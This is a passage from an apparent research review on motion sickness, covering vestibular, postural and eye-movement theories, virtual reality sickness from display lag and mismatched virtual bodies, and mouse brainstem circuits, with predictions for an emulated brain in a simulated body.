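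The same ten men had already completed a head-movement task in a room rotating at up to 20 revolutions per minute, and none of them got sick. Only three of the healthy men finished the fastest stage with very minor symptoms. Earlier groups without balance function had also avoided typical motion sickness during aerobatics and weightless flight. Ten people is a small sample. If one in four people like them could get seasick, there would still be about a 6% chance that a group of ten included nobody who could. But the other tests gave similar results, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

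Moving scenes produced a similar result. Cheung, Howard and Money (1991), in *Visually-induced sickness in normal and bilaterally labyrinthine-defective subjects*, placed each volunteer's head at the centre of a sphere three metres wide and lined with random dots. The sphere turned at 30 to 60 degrees a second while the volunteer kept still. Nine people with healthy balance organs reported symptoms in 21 of 27 trials. Six people without balance function had no symptoms when the scene rolled sideways or pitched forward and back.

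The exceptions come from two later studies. Johnson, Sunahara and Landolt (1999), in *Importance of the vestibular system in visually induced nausea and self-vection*, tested fifteen healthy people, eighteen who had lost the balance organs on one side through surgery and six who had lost them on both sides. The participants watched a moving scene and nodded their heads during part of the experiment. Nausea from the nodding was more common in the healthy group than in either surgical group. Lucakova, Keshavarz and Golding (2023) cite the study as evidence that a very small minority of people without balance function may still get sick in this way. Maruta makes the stronger claim that it shows cutting both vestibular nerves did not change susceptibility, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rate of nausea in the surgical groups.

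The people who had lost vestibular function on both sides felt vection sooner and more intensely than the healthy volunteers, yet were less likely to feel nauseated. A strong illusion of movement is therefore not enough to cause sickness.

Murdin and colleagues' tilted-chair experiment included eight patients whose balance organs had failed on both sides. All eight lasted the full twenty minutes without reaching moderate nausea. Three had no symptoms. The other five had at least early symptoms, which on this scale need not include nausea. The diagnosis relied mainly on tests of the horizontal canals, so some patients may have kept part of their otolith function. The room was lit, so the moving view could also have caused symptoms. Patients with damage on only one side had no comparable protection.

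In practice, people seem to need a working vestibular system to become seasick or sick from other physical motion. They usually need one to become sick from moving scenes too, though the 1999 study does not rule out rare exceptions. This evidence covers only motion, and people without a working vestibular system may still become nauseated from other causes.

### Postural instability

Gary Riccio and Thomas Stoffregen, two ecological psychologists, proposed in 1991 that motion sickness comes from prolonged loss of stable control over the body. Ordinary habits of standing don't work on a moving ship, so a new passenger sways and overcorrects until they learn better ones. In their theory, this instability causes the sickness directly, and the brain does not need to compare its sensory signals with a prediction. If they are right, the instability should appear before the first symptoms, and people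 who stay stable should not get sick.

Stoffregen and Riccio (1991) argued in *An Ecological Critique of the Sensory Conflict Theory of Motion Sickness* that conflict theorists tacitly assume that the senses normally agree. They thought the brain had no reason to expect this. A passenger on a smooth train, for instance, sees the landscape move without feeling any acceleration, and this difference indicates a steady speed. People use such differences to control their behaviour. If no single pattern of signals is normal, the theory has no principled way to distinguish conflicts that cause sickness from harmless ones. Stoffregen has called the theory unfalsifiable, according to Scientific American's *Finding Balance*.

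The observer model answers part of this objection, because the signals it predicts for the different senses need not agree. On a smooth train, it predicts a moving view but little motion signal from the balance organs. The model could also be proved wrong, for example if experienced pilots were less prone to simulator sickness than trainees. But part of the objection still stands, because Lackner, who favours a broader version of conflict theory, acknowledges that researchers don't know why some conflicts make people sick while others only change how they perceive their own movement.

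The best support for Riccio and Stoffregen's theory comes from studies of standing volunteers who watched a moving scene. Oman and Cullen cite two, published in 1998 and 2002, in which people whose posture was more disturbed had more intense symptoms afterward. Oman and Cullen suggest that the missing balance signals disturb posture first and cause sickness later. Nausea takes minutes to build, so sway could easily come first without causing it.

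Other studies have failed to find the links one might expect:

- *Postural stability in individuals with and without motion sickness* reports no significant difference between the two groups in the balance test that depends most on the vestibular system, although some earlier studies had found one. This test measures balance in general and doesn't show whether people sway more just before they become ill.
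- *Susceptibility to motion sickness is not increased* (2015) describes an online survey in which people with spinal cord injuries compared their susceptibility before and after the injury. It had not increased, whatever the level of the injury. The survey relied on memory, though, and people who no longer stand may face fewer situations that challenge their posture.

The men on the Navy's ship are harder for the theory to explain. Nearly all their scores on a set of balance tests fell in the lowest percentile, yet they did not get seasick. A defender could reply that the men had had years to learn other ways of controlling their bodies, and that they secured themselves to chairs during the storm. The tilted-chair experiment is harder to explain away. Murdin and colleagues restrained the head, torso, legs and feet of their healthy volunteers, which left little room for postural instability,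 and every volunteer still developed symptoms.

Oman and Cullen note that supporting the head or lying down makes people less susceptible. Both theories can explain this, since doing either leaves less of the body to control and may reduce unexpected head movement. Instability may be a useful warning sign and might add to sickness, but sickness does not seem to require it.

### Eye movements

Eye-movement theories attribute sickness to the effort of keeping the view steady. When the head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the opposite way. A passenger reading in a car has to suppress this reflex to keep looking at the page, and Lackner notes that almost any situation that requires such suppression can make people sick. According to these theories, signals from the strained eye muscles could help trigger nausea.

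The main evidence against eye movements as the general cause of sickness comes from blind people. Graybiel found that head tilts during rotation made them sick as readily as sighted people with their eyes closed. Some of his volunteers had been blind from birth, and such people lack the eye-movement reflex altogether. Moving the eyes also doesn't make people sick by itself. Eye movements may still contribute to some cases, particularly those involving screens.

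Reflexive eye movements are also useful as a measurement. After a sudden turn, the canal nerve's signal decays with a time constant of 3 to 6 seconds, but the eye movements last longer because a brainstem circuit called velocity storage sustains the estimate of rotation. Maruta reports that repeated rotation in the dark shortens this storage and also seems to reduce susceptibility to motion sickness, as does the drug baclofen. He cautions that the two effects may occur together without one causing the other.

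### Why conflict should cause nausea at all

None of these theories explains why confusing movement should make people feel like vomiting, which does nothing to help them keep their balance. Treisman proposed an evolutionary answer in 1977. Some poisons disturb the senses or the control of movement, so an animal may have eaten one if the signals from its eyes, balance organs and body position repeatedly disagree. Vomiting gets rid of any poison still in the stomach. On this view, motion sickness happens by accident when a boat or car produces the same disturbance as a poison.

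The premise is reasonable, since alcohol can stimulate the balance organs directly. There is also some evidence that the balance system takes part in the response to poisons. According to Lackner, people who have lost vestibular function tend to be immune to drugs that cause vomiting, as well as to motion sickness. We would expect this if evolution had made the balance organs part of a poison detector, but it could also mean that the two systems merely share some neural pathways.

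Oman's 2012 review found the evidence for the poison hypothesis equivocal and partly contradictory. His alternative is based on a region of the brainstem that helps to maintain the brain's blood supply, detect unexpected disturbances of posture and expel poisons. The systems for these tasks share components but normally work independently. A stumble activates the conflict neurons only briefly, but a long boat trip keeps them active for hours, and their signals may spill over into the system for expelling poisons. People have travelled by boat for only about 150 to 200 generations, which would leave little time for evolution to remove the fault.

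Treisman's hypothesis also has a problem with timing. By the time a poison reaches the brain and disturbs balance, some of it has already left the stomach, so vomiting can't remove that part. Vomiting could still remove the rest, and the nausea could teach the animal to avoid the food. Babies are also hard for the hypothesis to explain, since they put all sorts of things in their mouths before they can walk but don't yet get motion sick. In Quartz's *We still don't understand motion sickness*, Stoffregen objects that the hypothesis is untestable and doesn't explain why only some people get sick.

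Another suggestion is that unusual motion upsets the reflexes that maintain blood flow to the brain. Golding (2006) cites a centrifuge study in which blood flow to the brain fell before nausea began. In weightless flight, however, the blood pressure responses of people who got sick overlapped considerably with those of people who did not.

### Predictions for a simulated body

These theories make different predictions for an emulated brain, assuming that the scan preserves the brain's internal model and its circuits for balance and nausea, and that the emulation can feel. If sickness comes from violated expectations, an emulation could become nauseated even when all its simulated senses agree. Half-strength gravity might be enough, since weightlessness makes astronauts sick in their first days in orbit.

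The subjective vertical theory predicts more narrowly that an error in how fast the simulated body turns about an upright axis might be confusing but would cause little sickness, while an error that made gravity seem to tilt or circle the head could cause severe sickness. The human evidence for this comes from the experiments with upright and tilted chairs.

According to the postural theory, standing on simulated legs that responded late could make an emulation sick until it learned to control them. The theory also implies that an emulation that lay still or had no posture to maintain should be safe, however badly its signals matched. But the restrained volunteers became ill in the tilted chair, which is a good reason not to rely on this prediction. Eye-movement theories predict a risk only if the simulated body has moving eyes or sends the brain signals from eye muscles.

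Treisman's hypothesis and Oman's alternative don't specify which signals would be dangerous, but both imply that sickness wouldn't require a poison or a stomach. The link between disturbed balance and nausea is in the brain, so an accurate copy of the brain should include it.

Leaving out vestibular input altogether may not protect an emulation from sickness. The ten men coped well with the storm, but they had lived without balance function for a long time, and a newly disconnected brain might not respond as theirs did. Sudden vestibular disease often causes nausea and vomiting, and losing the input from only one side does not reliably prevent sickness, even after recovery.

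## Virtual reality sickness and mismatches with a virtual body

Wearing a virtual reality headset is the closest that people come to living in a badly matched simulated body. Researchers can add an error of known size to what the headset shows and ask people how sick it makes them, which would be hard to do on a ship.

### How a headset creates conflict

The picture in a headset is always slightly late because sensors have to detect that the head has moved, software has to work out the new view, and the screens have to show it. This delay is called display lag. If someone turns their head to the right at 100 degrees a second and the lag is 50 milliseconds, the head turns 100 × 0.05 = 5 degrees in that time, so the picture shows the view from 5 degrees further left. A stationary virtual chair appears 5 degrees too far to the right, then slides back when the head stops. If the person keeps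 looking around, the whole room seems to sway.

A desktop monitor doesn't have this lag when the head turns, because the monitor stays still and its image shifts across the eye at once. In a 2016 experiment by Dennison and colleagues, 11 of 20 people became too sick to finish a simulation in a headset, but none dropped out when they used a monitor. Lag may explain part of the difference, but a headset also fills much more of the view and hides the real room.

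Artificial locomotion causes a different conflict. Few people have a room big enough to walk through a virtual city, so they push a thumbstick and the view glides forward while their body stays still. The missing signal is acceleration, so a steady glide should cause little conflict, as on a smooth train. The conflict should be worst when the view speeds up, slows down or turns. Nie, Hutton Pospick and colleagues (2025) note in *Peripheral Teleportation* that virtual turns are more likely to cause discomfort than movement in a straight line.

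The picture can also move by the wrong amount. If the view turns 1.1 degrees for every degree that the head turns, a 60-degree turn leaves the view 6 degrees out of place. This error remains after the head stops, unlike an error from lag. A world drawn at the wrong size has a similar effect on straight movements, since leaning 10 centimetres in a half-size room looks like leaning 20 centimetres in a normal one. Better software can correct the scale and shorten the lag, but it can't supply the missing acceleration.

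### Measuring the head's mismatch

Sensory conflict is hard to measure directly because it depends on what the brain predicted. In *Cybersickness in Head-Mounted Displays*, Palmisano, Allison and Kim (2020) propose instead measuring the difference between the virtual and physical head pose (DVP), which any headset can record. The physical head pose is the head's actual position and direction, and the virtual head pose is the position and direction from which the software draws the picture. Palmisano and colleagues argue that people get sick when this difference is large and keeps changing.

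For a head turning about one axis with a constant lag L, the difference at time t is

DVP(t) = θ(t) − θ(t − L)

where θ is the angle of the head. To produce a known lag, Palmisano and colleagues stored the headset's tracking data in a loop of computer memory and used each reading a set number of frames later. At 90 frames a second, a wait of 18 frames adds 200 milliseconds to the system's own lag of about 4. After each trial they took the recorded head angles and subtracted the angle from the same number of frames earlier.

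The measure depends on how people move as well as on the lag. If someone nods smoothly through an angle A on either side of level, f times a second, the largest difference is 2A sin(πfL). For nods of 20 degrees each way, it comes to:

| Lag | One nod every two seconds | One nod every second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 1.3 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| 50 milliseconds | 3.1 degrees | 6.3 degrees |
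| 204 milliseconds | 12.6 degrees | 23.9 degrees |

In an experiment that Palmisano and colleagues re-analysed, thirty people nodded at these two speeds for 12 seconds at a time while looking at a virtual room. Their sickness ratings rose with the mean, the peak and the variability of the difference, and faster nodding made them sicker. *Differences in virtual and physical head orientation predict sickness* reports the same pattern for nodding, turning the head from side to side and tipping it toward the shoulder, with up to 222 milliseconds of added lag.

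These experiments could not easily show which property of the mismatch matters. During perfectly regular nodding, the mean size of the mismatch is always 64% of its peak and the standard deviation is always 71% of the peak, so all three rise together. A 2024 study, *Testing the 'differences in virtual and physical head pose'*, delayed the picture about one axis at a time. When the lag and the head movement shared an axis, the difference in head pose predicted 73–76% of the variance in sickness among the 32 participants. Both the size of the difference and how it changed over time contributed.

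That is a very strong relationship, but it does not mean that lag causes three-quarters of the cybersickness in ordinary use. The researchers varied the lag while keeping the room and the instructed movement the same, so few other factors could cause differences in sickness.

The 2024 study also counts against the subjective vertical theory, which implies that a delay in the picture during side-to-side turns should be harmless. The delay made people about as sick as one during nodding. Palmisano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that raises a similar problem for the theory, in which people sat upright with their heads fixed inside a rotating striped drum. Tilting the drum by 5 or 10 degrees made them sick sooner, as the theory predicts, but they also got sick when it was upright. Errors involving gravity may well be the most sickening kind, but eliminating them would not be enough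 to make a simulated body safe.

Three studies from 2001 and 2011 added lag without making people significantly sicker. Palmisano and colleagues point out, as an explanation, that those systems already had a lag of roughly 40 to 70 milliseconds. This isn't entirely convincing, because in their own experiments sickness kept rising until lag reached about 200 milliseconds. Perhaps people in the earlier studies moved their heads more slowly, which would have kept the mismatch small despite the added lag.

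Irregular lag also makes people sick. Stauffert and colleagues (2018) added random delays of up to 61 milliseconds to a system with a lag of about 36 milliseconds, and the people exposed to them became sicker than a control group. In another experiment, a lag that grew and shrank once every five seconds made people sicker than one that did so every second. Physical motion is also most sickening when it repeats roughly every five seconds.

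The direction of the error also seems to matter. *Vection and cybersickness generated by head-and-display motion in the Oculus Rift* (Palmisano, Mursic and Kim, 2017) compared pictures that responded to head movements in different ways. People were sickest when the picture responded in the wrong direction, but no sicker when it ignored their head movements than when it responded correctly. The second result is surprising if any mismatch in head pose makes people ill.

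Palmisano and colleagues extend their hypothesis to a virtual roller coaster, where the passenger's virtual head moves along the track while the physical head stays in place. The measure is less useful here because a long, smooth glide would produce a very large difference in position, but the balance organs would barely respond to such a glide even if it were real. Predicting sickness from a ride would require knowing which changes in the difference the balance organs should have detected, and that depends on the internal model the measure was supposed to avoid.

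### What a sickness score means

Most studies measure cybersickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which Robert Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993 for use with flight simulators. People rate 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The symptoms form three overlapping subscales of seven items each:

- **Nausea:** general discomfort, increased salivation, sweating, nausea, difficulty concentrating, stomach awareness and burping.
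- **Oculomotor:** general discomfort, fatigue, headache, eye strain, difficulty focusing, difficulty concentrating and blurred vision.
- **Disorientation:** difficulty focusing, nausea, fullness of the head, blurred vision, dizziness with the eyes open, dizziness with the eyes closed, and vertigo.

To score the questionnaire, a researcher adds up the ratings in each subscale and multiplies the sums by 9.54, 7.58 and 13.92 respectively. For the total score, the researcher adds the three unmultiplied sums and multiplies the result by 3.74. Five symptoms, including nausea, count twice.

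A high total therefore need not involve any nausea. Suppose a person's only symptoms are fatigue, headache, eye strain, difficulty focusing and blurred vision, all slight. The oculomotor sum is 5, the disorientation sum is 2 and the nausea sum is 0, so the total is 7 × 3.74 = 26.2. Caserman, Garcia-Agundez and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersickness in current-generation virtual reality head-mounted displays*, give the usual cut-offs, under which a total of 20 or more indicates a "bad simulator". A second person whose only symptom is moderate nausea has a nausea sum of 2 and a disorientation sum of 2, for a much lower total of 15.0.

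The multipliers also make comparisons between subscales misleading. In *Beyond the Lab*, Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026) recruited 263 adults who owned Meta Quest headsets to sit through a simulated fairground ride at home. On average, disorientation rose by 72.2 points, nausea by 56.0 and oculomotor symptoms by 32.9. Once these increases are divided by the multipliers, nausea has the largest, at 5.9 out of a possible 21, followed by disorientation at 5.2 and oculomotor symptoms at 4.3.

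Caserman and colleagues report that disorientation predominates in cybersickness, whereas nausea predominates in ordinary motion sickness. This may be true, but a ranking of multiplied scores is weak evidence for it. Even the nausea subscale includes sweating and poor concentration, so the most relevant human data on whether an emulation would feel nauseated are direct ratings of nausea, such as those from the volunteers on the virtual roller coaster.

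Many studies also use the Fast Motion Sickness Scale, a single rating that participants repeat about every minute. It shows when sickness begins, although its upper end mixes nausea with general discomfort.

### How many people get sick

Caserman and colleagues report that in studies from about 1995 to 2005, 60–95% of people had some symptoms in virtual environments and about 6–13% stopped early. Their review of 49 publications from 2013 to 2019 groups the results by headset. Of 239 people who used the first Oculus Rift development kit in applications where the visual motion didn't match the body's, 24.5% withdrew. Of 429 users of the second kit, 9.6% did. Sickness scores were significantly lower with the HTC Vive, a later headset, than with either kit.

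Caserman and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from a change in how people moved around, since Vive users could often walk instead of steering with a controller. Better screens may not be the main reason. The second development kit had a sharper, faster display than the first, but sickness scores for the two did not differ significantly.

Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays*, pooled 55 articles and found an average total score of 28. Games had the highest average, at about 34. The usual cut-offs would class a simulator with a score of 28 as bad. Those cut-offs may be too strict for headsets, but the scores do show that symptoms were common.

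Sickness is still common in recent studies with newer headsets. Gottsacker and colleagues put 263 people on a ride that lasted up to eight minutes and sped up every thirty seconds. The software stopped the ride when someone reached the highest possible rating, which 130 people did, half of them within four minutes. Nie and colleagues had ninety students steer through a virtual city for up to 25 minutes. Of the thirty with an ordinary view, half had stopped after about six minutes, and 26 said afterward that they felt motion sick. Demirseren and Adhanom (2026), in *How Early Can You Tell?*, analysed a gentler task, in which 19 of 22 people completed a session of up to 20 minutes.

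| Study | Headset and sample | Sickness score | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caserman and colleagues | First Oculus Rift kit, 239 people | 41.4 afterward | 24.5% |
| Caserman and colleagues | Second Oculus Rift kit, 429 people | 39.3 afterward | 9.6% |
| Nie and colleagues, ordinary view | Meta Quest 2, 30 people | Average rise of 69.1 | Half by about six minutes |
| Gottsacker and colleagues | Meta Quest 2, 3 and 3S, 263 people | Average rise of 57.6 | 49% reached the maximum rating |
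| Demirseren and Adhanom | HTC Vive Pro Eye, 22 people | Median rise of 44.9 among the 19 who finished | 14% did not finish |

The newer scores are higher, but that doesn't mean headsets have become worse. The fairground ride was designed to make people sick, and the city paths each required 35 turns. The samples are also selective in ways that bias the scores in opposite directions. People who get badly sick are less likely to own a headset or answer an advertisement for a sickness study, which lowers the scores. Nie and colleagues' students were all between 19 and 27, which probably raises them, because in Gottsacker and colleagues' sample, scores rose about 6.5 points less for each extra decade of age.

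The rate of cybersickness therefore varies. Most people feel some symptoms during a demanding ride, and at least a large minority want to stop. Vomiting is rare, according to Palmisano and colleagues, perhaps because people can take the headset off first.

### What makes it better or worse

How people move through a virtual world clearly affects how sick they feel. Llorach and colleagues (2014) had 55 people explore a virtual villa by walking and 61 explore it with a game controller. The average sickness score was 15.9 for the walkers and 32.3 for the controller users, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. None of the walkers withdrew, compared with 11% of the controller users. The comparison is less clean because the walkers stood while the controller users sat, but standing should, if anything, make people sicker.

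Teleporting, in which the view jumps to a new place without gliding there, generally causes less sickness than continuous movement. Since the jumps remove most of the visual motion, this suggests that seeing motion causes more sickness than seeing a place the body hasn't moved to. Teleporting can also leave people unsure of where they are.

The evidence on field of view is mixed. Motion at the edges of the view strongly affects balance and vection, so many games black out the edges while the player moves. *Visual Factors in Cybersickness* (2025), a meta-analysis of 97 studies, found that this consistently reduced sickness. But in Nie and colleagues' experiment, the average discomfort rating was 4.6 with blacked-out edges and 4.5 without, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. With thirty people in each group, this result is still compatible with a benefit of nearly half a standard deviation,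 so it doesn't refute the meta-analysis.

A third group in the same experiment did much better. The edges of their view showed the city from a viewpoint that jumped forward once a second instead of gliding, so the edges moved smoothly only when they moved their heads. Their average discomfort was 2.9, about 0.8 standard deviations below the group with an ordinary view, and half of them lasted more than 20 minutes. This is good evidence that a picture matching the head's real movement reduces discomfort, even if it covers only the edges. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit could come from distraction.

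Sickness scores at the end did not differ significantly among the three groups, because people stopped when they felt ill. Those with better protection took longer to reach roughly the same state, so a questionnaire given only at the end would not have shown the benefit.

The meta-analysis also found that a stable visual background reduced sickness, while oscillating scenes, motion in several directions at once and simulated rotation about a tilted axis increased it. It also covered resolution, contrast and brightness, but did not identify them as having a consistent effect. Drawing a virtual nose in the middle of the view once looked promising, but Nie and colleagues note that a larger experiment failed to reproduce the result.

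Depth may affect cybersickness more than sharpness does. *Effects of stereopsis on vection, presence and cybersickness* reports that stereoscopic viewing increased sickness. Palmisano, Szalla and Kim (2019) found in *Monocular viewing protects against cybersickness produced by head movements in the oculus rift* that covering one eye seemed to protect people from the effects of added lag.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger vection makes people sicker. Many studies have found a link, but others have found none or the reverse, and Ji and colleagues (2009) made people sick with visual motion that produced no vection. Moving images can apparently disturb the brain's estimate of motion without making people feel that they are moving.

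### When the virtual body does not match

Embodiment is the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. It includes a sense of ownership ("this is my hand") and a sense of control ("I am moving it"). Neither is necessary for cybersickness. Gottsacker and colleagues' ride showed no virtual body, and about half the riders still reached the maximum rating.

Experiments on body ownership grew out of the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998. An experimenter hides a person's real hand, places a rubber hand in view, and strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and when they point to their hidden hand, they point too close to the rubber one. Vision and proprioception give conflicting information about where the hand is, and the brain resolves the conflict by shifting its estimate. This usually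 causes a strange feeling about the hand rather than nausea.

Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki (2009) delayed what people saw of the stroking and found that the illusion was strong with delays of up to about 300 milliseconds and weaker beyond that. Delaying the whole view by 200 milliseconds made people sicker within 12 seconds of nodding. The brain seems to tolerate a delay in seeing the hand far better than a delay in the whole view, though the comparison is rough because a still hand is a much gentler test than a moving head.

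Virtual reality designers exploit this tolerance in a technique called retargeting, which gradually bends the virtual hand's path away from the real hand's. A person who reaches for three virtual cubes can then touch the same real cube each time without noticing. If the shift is too large, the virtual hand starts to feel wrong or hard to control. Retargeting experiments have mainly measured ownership, control and accuracy, and many did not measure nausea. They provide no evidence that a displaced hand makes people sick, but they were not designed to rule it out.

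Two studies tested whole-body mismatches. *The effect of posture on virtual walking experience using foot vibrations* reports that showing people a walker's view while their own posture was different did not significantly raise their scores for eye strain or disorientation. Scores were low throughout, and the questionnaire has no nausea subscale, so the study could have missed nausea.

In *Just Roll with It*, Croucher, Kourtesis and Papaioannou (2025) took sixteen people on virtual car journeys and compared each person's trunk lean with the lean the bends required. Every extra unit of mismatch raised the odds of a higher sickness rating by 5%. However, the eight people who practised leaning into the bends were not significantly less sick than the other eight. Leaning also tilts the head, and the researchers calculated lean from the headset's position, so the small effect could have come from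 the balance organs rather than from proprioception in the trunk.

### Harris's pain hypothesis

A mismatched limb might cause pain instead of nausea. A. J. Harris proposed this in *Cortical origin of pathological pain* (1999) to explain pain without an obvious injury, such as pain in an amputated limb. He suggested that if the brain's map of the body becomes disorganised, the brain may wrongly register a conflict between an intended movement and the movement that follows. That conflict would cause pain in the same way that a conflict between vision and balance causes motion sickness.

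Candy McCabe and colleagues tested the idea on 41 healthy volunteers in 2005. Each volunteer sat with a mirror between their arms or legs, so that the reflection of one limb appeared in place of the other. The reflection matched the hidden limb's movement when both limbs moved together, but when they moved in opposite directions, the volunteer saw a limb going one way and felt it going the other.

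Twenty-seven of the volunteers reported unusual sensations at some point, most often when the limbs moved in opposite directions in front of the mirror. The sensations included numbness, pins and needles, aching and, in some cases, definite pain. Nausea is not among the symptoms in the published summary.

This supports Harris less than it may seem to. Most of the sensations were odd rather than painful, and people moving their limbs in front of a mirror may notice sensations they would normally ignore when a researcher asks about them. Moseley and colleagues (2006) disturbed proprioception by vibrating muscles instead, and reported "symptoms of peculiarity, foreignness and swelling, but not pain". Wand and colleagues (2014) used mirrors and found that conflicting movement did not change healthy people's sensitivity to pain.

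The analogy between pain and nausea therefore looks doubtful, at least for brief conflicts in healthy people. Conflicting signals about head movement reliably cause nausea within minutes, but when the mismatch involves a limb, people reliably feel little more than strangeness. People who already have chronic pain might respond differently, and nobody has kept a healthy person's limbs mismatched for months. If Harris turned out to be right about such cases, a badly matched simulated body could cause pain without any simulated injury.

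### Vision, balance or proprioception

In virtual reality, the sensory error is nearly always visual. The evidence that it causes sickness is strong, because sickness increased with the size of the error when experimenters changed only what people saw. But whether the error causes nausea seems to depend on the balance organs, since people without balance function rarely get sick from moving scenes. That evidence is fairly consistent, but it comes from small groups of patients.

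The role of proprioception is harder to isolate. Turning the head stimulates the neck and the balance organs together, so the experiments on lag can't separate their effects. But the volunteers in the tilted chair developed symptoms with their heads strapped still, so sickness evidently doesn't require a conflict involving active neck movement. There is little evidence that mismatches involving the arms and legs cause nausea, but few experiments have looked for it.

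For a simulated body, this suggests that signals about head movement need the most care. A virtual arm that responds late would probably feel foreign or clumsy before it made an emulation sick, assuming the emulated brain weighs its signals as the original did. Legs that respond late could be worse, because stumbling also moves the head in ways the brain did not predict.

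## From the vestibular nuclei to nausea

A false signal about head movement first enters the brain at the vestibular nuclei, and somewhere beyond them it leads to nausea. Researchers have traced the route mainly in mice, because genetic tools let them switch one type of neuron on or off and see what changes. But mice can't vomit or describe how they feel, so researchers have to infer nausea from other signs.

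### How to tell whether a mouse feels sick

Conditioned flavour avoidance is probably the best of these signs. A researcher gives an animal a drink with an unfamiliar taste, such as saccharin, makes the animal ill, and later offers the drink again. If the animal drinks less, it has presumably linked the taste with feeling ill. *Expression of Calcitonin Gene-Related Peptide in Efferent Vestibular System and Vestibular Nucleus*, a study of motion sickness in rats, describes the test as sensitive, stable and suitable for many species.

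The test takes place after the illness has passed, so clumsiness or exhaustion is unlikely to explain the result. But avoidance shows only that something unpleasant followed the taste. Fear or dizziness might cause the same avoidance, and an animal might learn to avoid the taste without consciously feeling anything.

Sick rodents also tend to eat clay, which has no food value. In *No Gain No Pain*, Idoux, Tagliabue and Beraneck (2018) measured clay as a share, by weight, of everything a mouse ate. They used this ratio to show that the motion sickness drug scopolamine protected mice from the effects of rotation.

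The ratio can mislead, though, because it rises when a mouse eats less food, even if it eats no more clay. A mouse that eats 0.2 grams of clay and 3.8 grams of food scores 5%. If it loses its appetite and eats only 1.8 grams of food with the same amount of clay, its score doubles to 10%. Clay-eating is also erratic in mice. Jiang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Modulation of the Claustrum–Postrhinal Cortex Circuit Alleviates Motion Sickness in Mice*, rotated mice for two hours a day over four days. The mice became less active and had trouble finding their way, but they did not eat significantly more clay.

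Body temperature is easier to measure, and it falls during motion sickness in people as well as in rodents. *Thermoregulatory correlates of nausea in rats and musk shrews* also reports that motion-sick people prefer cooler surroundings. Musk shrews are useful for checking such signs because they can vomit. *Understanding vestibular-related physiological functions could provide clues on adapting* cites an experiment in which shrews vomited about 14 times during ten minutes at double gravity, but shrews without working balance organs did not.

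But an animal can get colder without feeling sick. Abe, Yamaoka and colleagues (2020), in *VGLUT2-expressing neurons in the vestibular nuclear complex mediate gravitational stress-induced hypothermia*, found that double gravity cooled mice by reducing the activity of brown fat, a tissue that produces heat. This response is automatic and might happen in an animal that felt nothing.

Eating less and moving less are even weaker evidence of nausea, since a dizzy, frightened or exhausted mouse would do both. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but none measures the feeling itself.

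### Neurons that make still mice ill

Machuca Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues (2023), in *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion sickness-like behavior in mice*, looked for the vestibular neurons responsible for these signs. They rotated mice until the animals ate less, moved less and became colder. Silencing the excitatory neurons (those that activate other cells) in the vestibular nuclei showed that these neurons were important for the response. The researchers then narrowed the search to a subgroup that produces cholecystokinin (CCK), a signalling molecule that reduces appetite.

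The researchers tested this subgroup with optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that light from a thin fibre in the brain makes those neurons fire. Thomasy reports in *The Culprits Behind Motion Sickness* that activating the CCK neurons this way reproduced many of the signs of motion sickness.

Some of the CCK neurons connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that passes signals of malaise, pain and other threats to the forebrain. Activating only this connection made mice avoid a new food. A drug that blocks the CCK-A receptor, one of the proteins through which CCK acts, prevented the avoidance.

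In rotated mice, however, a CCK blocker stopped only some of the signs, so other signals probably contribute. Given this partial effect, it seems premature for the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, where much of the work took place, to call CCK-A blockers an excellent option for motion sickness. The university points out that doctors already use them for stomach problems.

In *Vestibular neurons link motion sickness, behavioural thermoregulation and metabolic balance in mice*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2025) identified excitatory neurons in the medial vestibular nucleus that respond to motion, and found that reactivating them reproduced motion sickness. Stimulating these neurons with light lowered the mice's body temperature through their connection to the parabrachial nucleus. When the researchers inhibited this connection, motion no longer lowered the animals' temperature. Together, these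 results are stronger evidence than activation alone because they show that the connection is both necessary and sufficient for the drop in temperature.

These neurons also seem to affect body temperature outside motion sickness. Baylor College of Medicine's *Motion sickness brain circuit may provide new options for treating obesity* reports that inhibiting them long-term made mice warmer and more active. These mice ate more than others but gained less weight. A fall in temperature may therefore be a sign that these neurons are active, but not that the animal feels sick.

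### Separate routes for movement and malaise

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound*, followed the signal further. They put each mouse in a tube that blocked its view, then spun it 300 times a minute for 40 seconds with its head 5 centimetres from the centre. The acceleration toward the centre is

a = (2πn/60)² × r

where n is the number of turns per minute and r is the distance from the centre in metres. Here it comes to about 49 metres per second squared, or five times the strength of gravity (5 g).

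After one session, the mice tumbled, they moved and ate less than usual, and their body temperature fell by an average of 3.6 °C. When the researchers repeated the session daily, the mice had stopped tumbling by the sixth day and instead circled briefly after each spin. On the tenth day they still ate less than mice that had not been spun, and their temperature still fell, so the change in their movement did not mean that they had recovered.

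Wan and colleagues compared several types of neuron in the medial vestibular nucleus. Among the specific types, those that produce the protein cerebellin-2 (Cbln2) had the strongest effect. Five seconds of light on these neurons made mice that had not been spun turn an average of 416 degrees. Activating them for longer with a drug made mice colder and less active, as a single spin did. The Cbln2 neurons hardly overlap with the CCK neurons, so at least two groups of vestibular cells can produce signs of motion sickness.

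The Cbln2 neurons connect to several regions. One is the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that helps to control movement. Another is the nucleus of the solitary tract, where signals from the balance system meet those from the gut and from the area postrema, which detects toxins in the blood. Wan and colleagues tested the two connections separately:

| What the researchers did | Turning or circling | Eating | Flavour avoidance |
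|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed Cbln2 neurons, then spun the mice for ten days | Reduced | Improved | Not reported |
| Destroyed only the Cbln2 neurons that connect to the periaqueductal gray, then spun the mice for ten days | Reduced | No significant change | Not reported |
| Activated the connection to the periaqueductal gray without spinning the mice | Strong turning | Not reported | Appeared |
| Activated the connection to the solitary tract without spinning the mice | No comparable effect | Not reported | Appeared |

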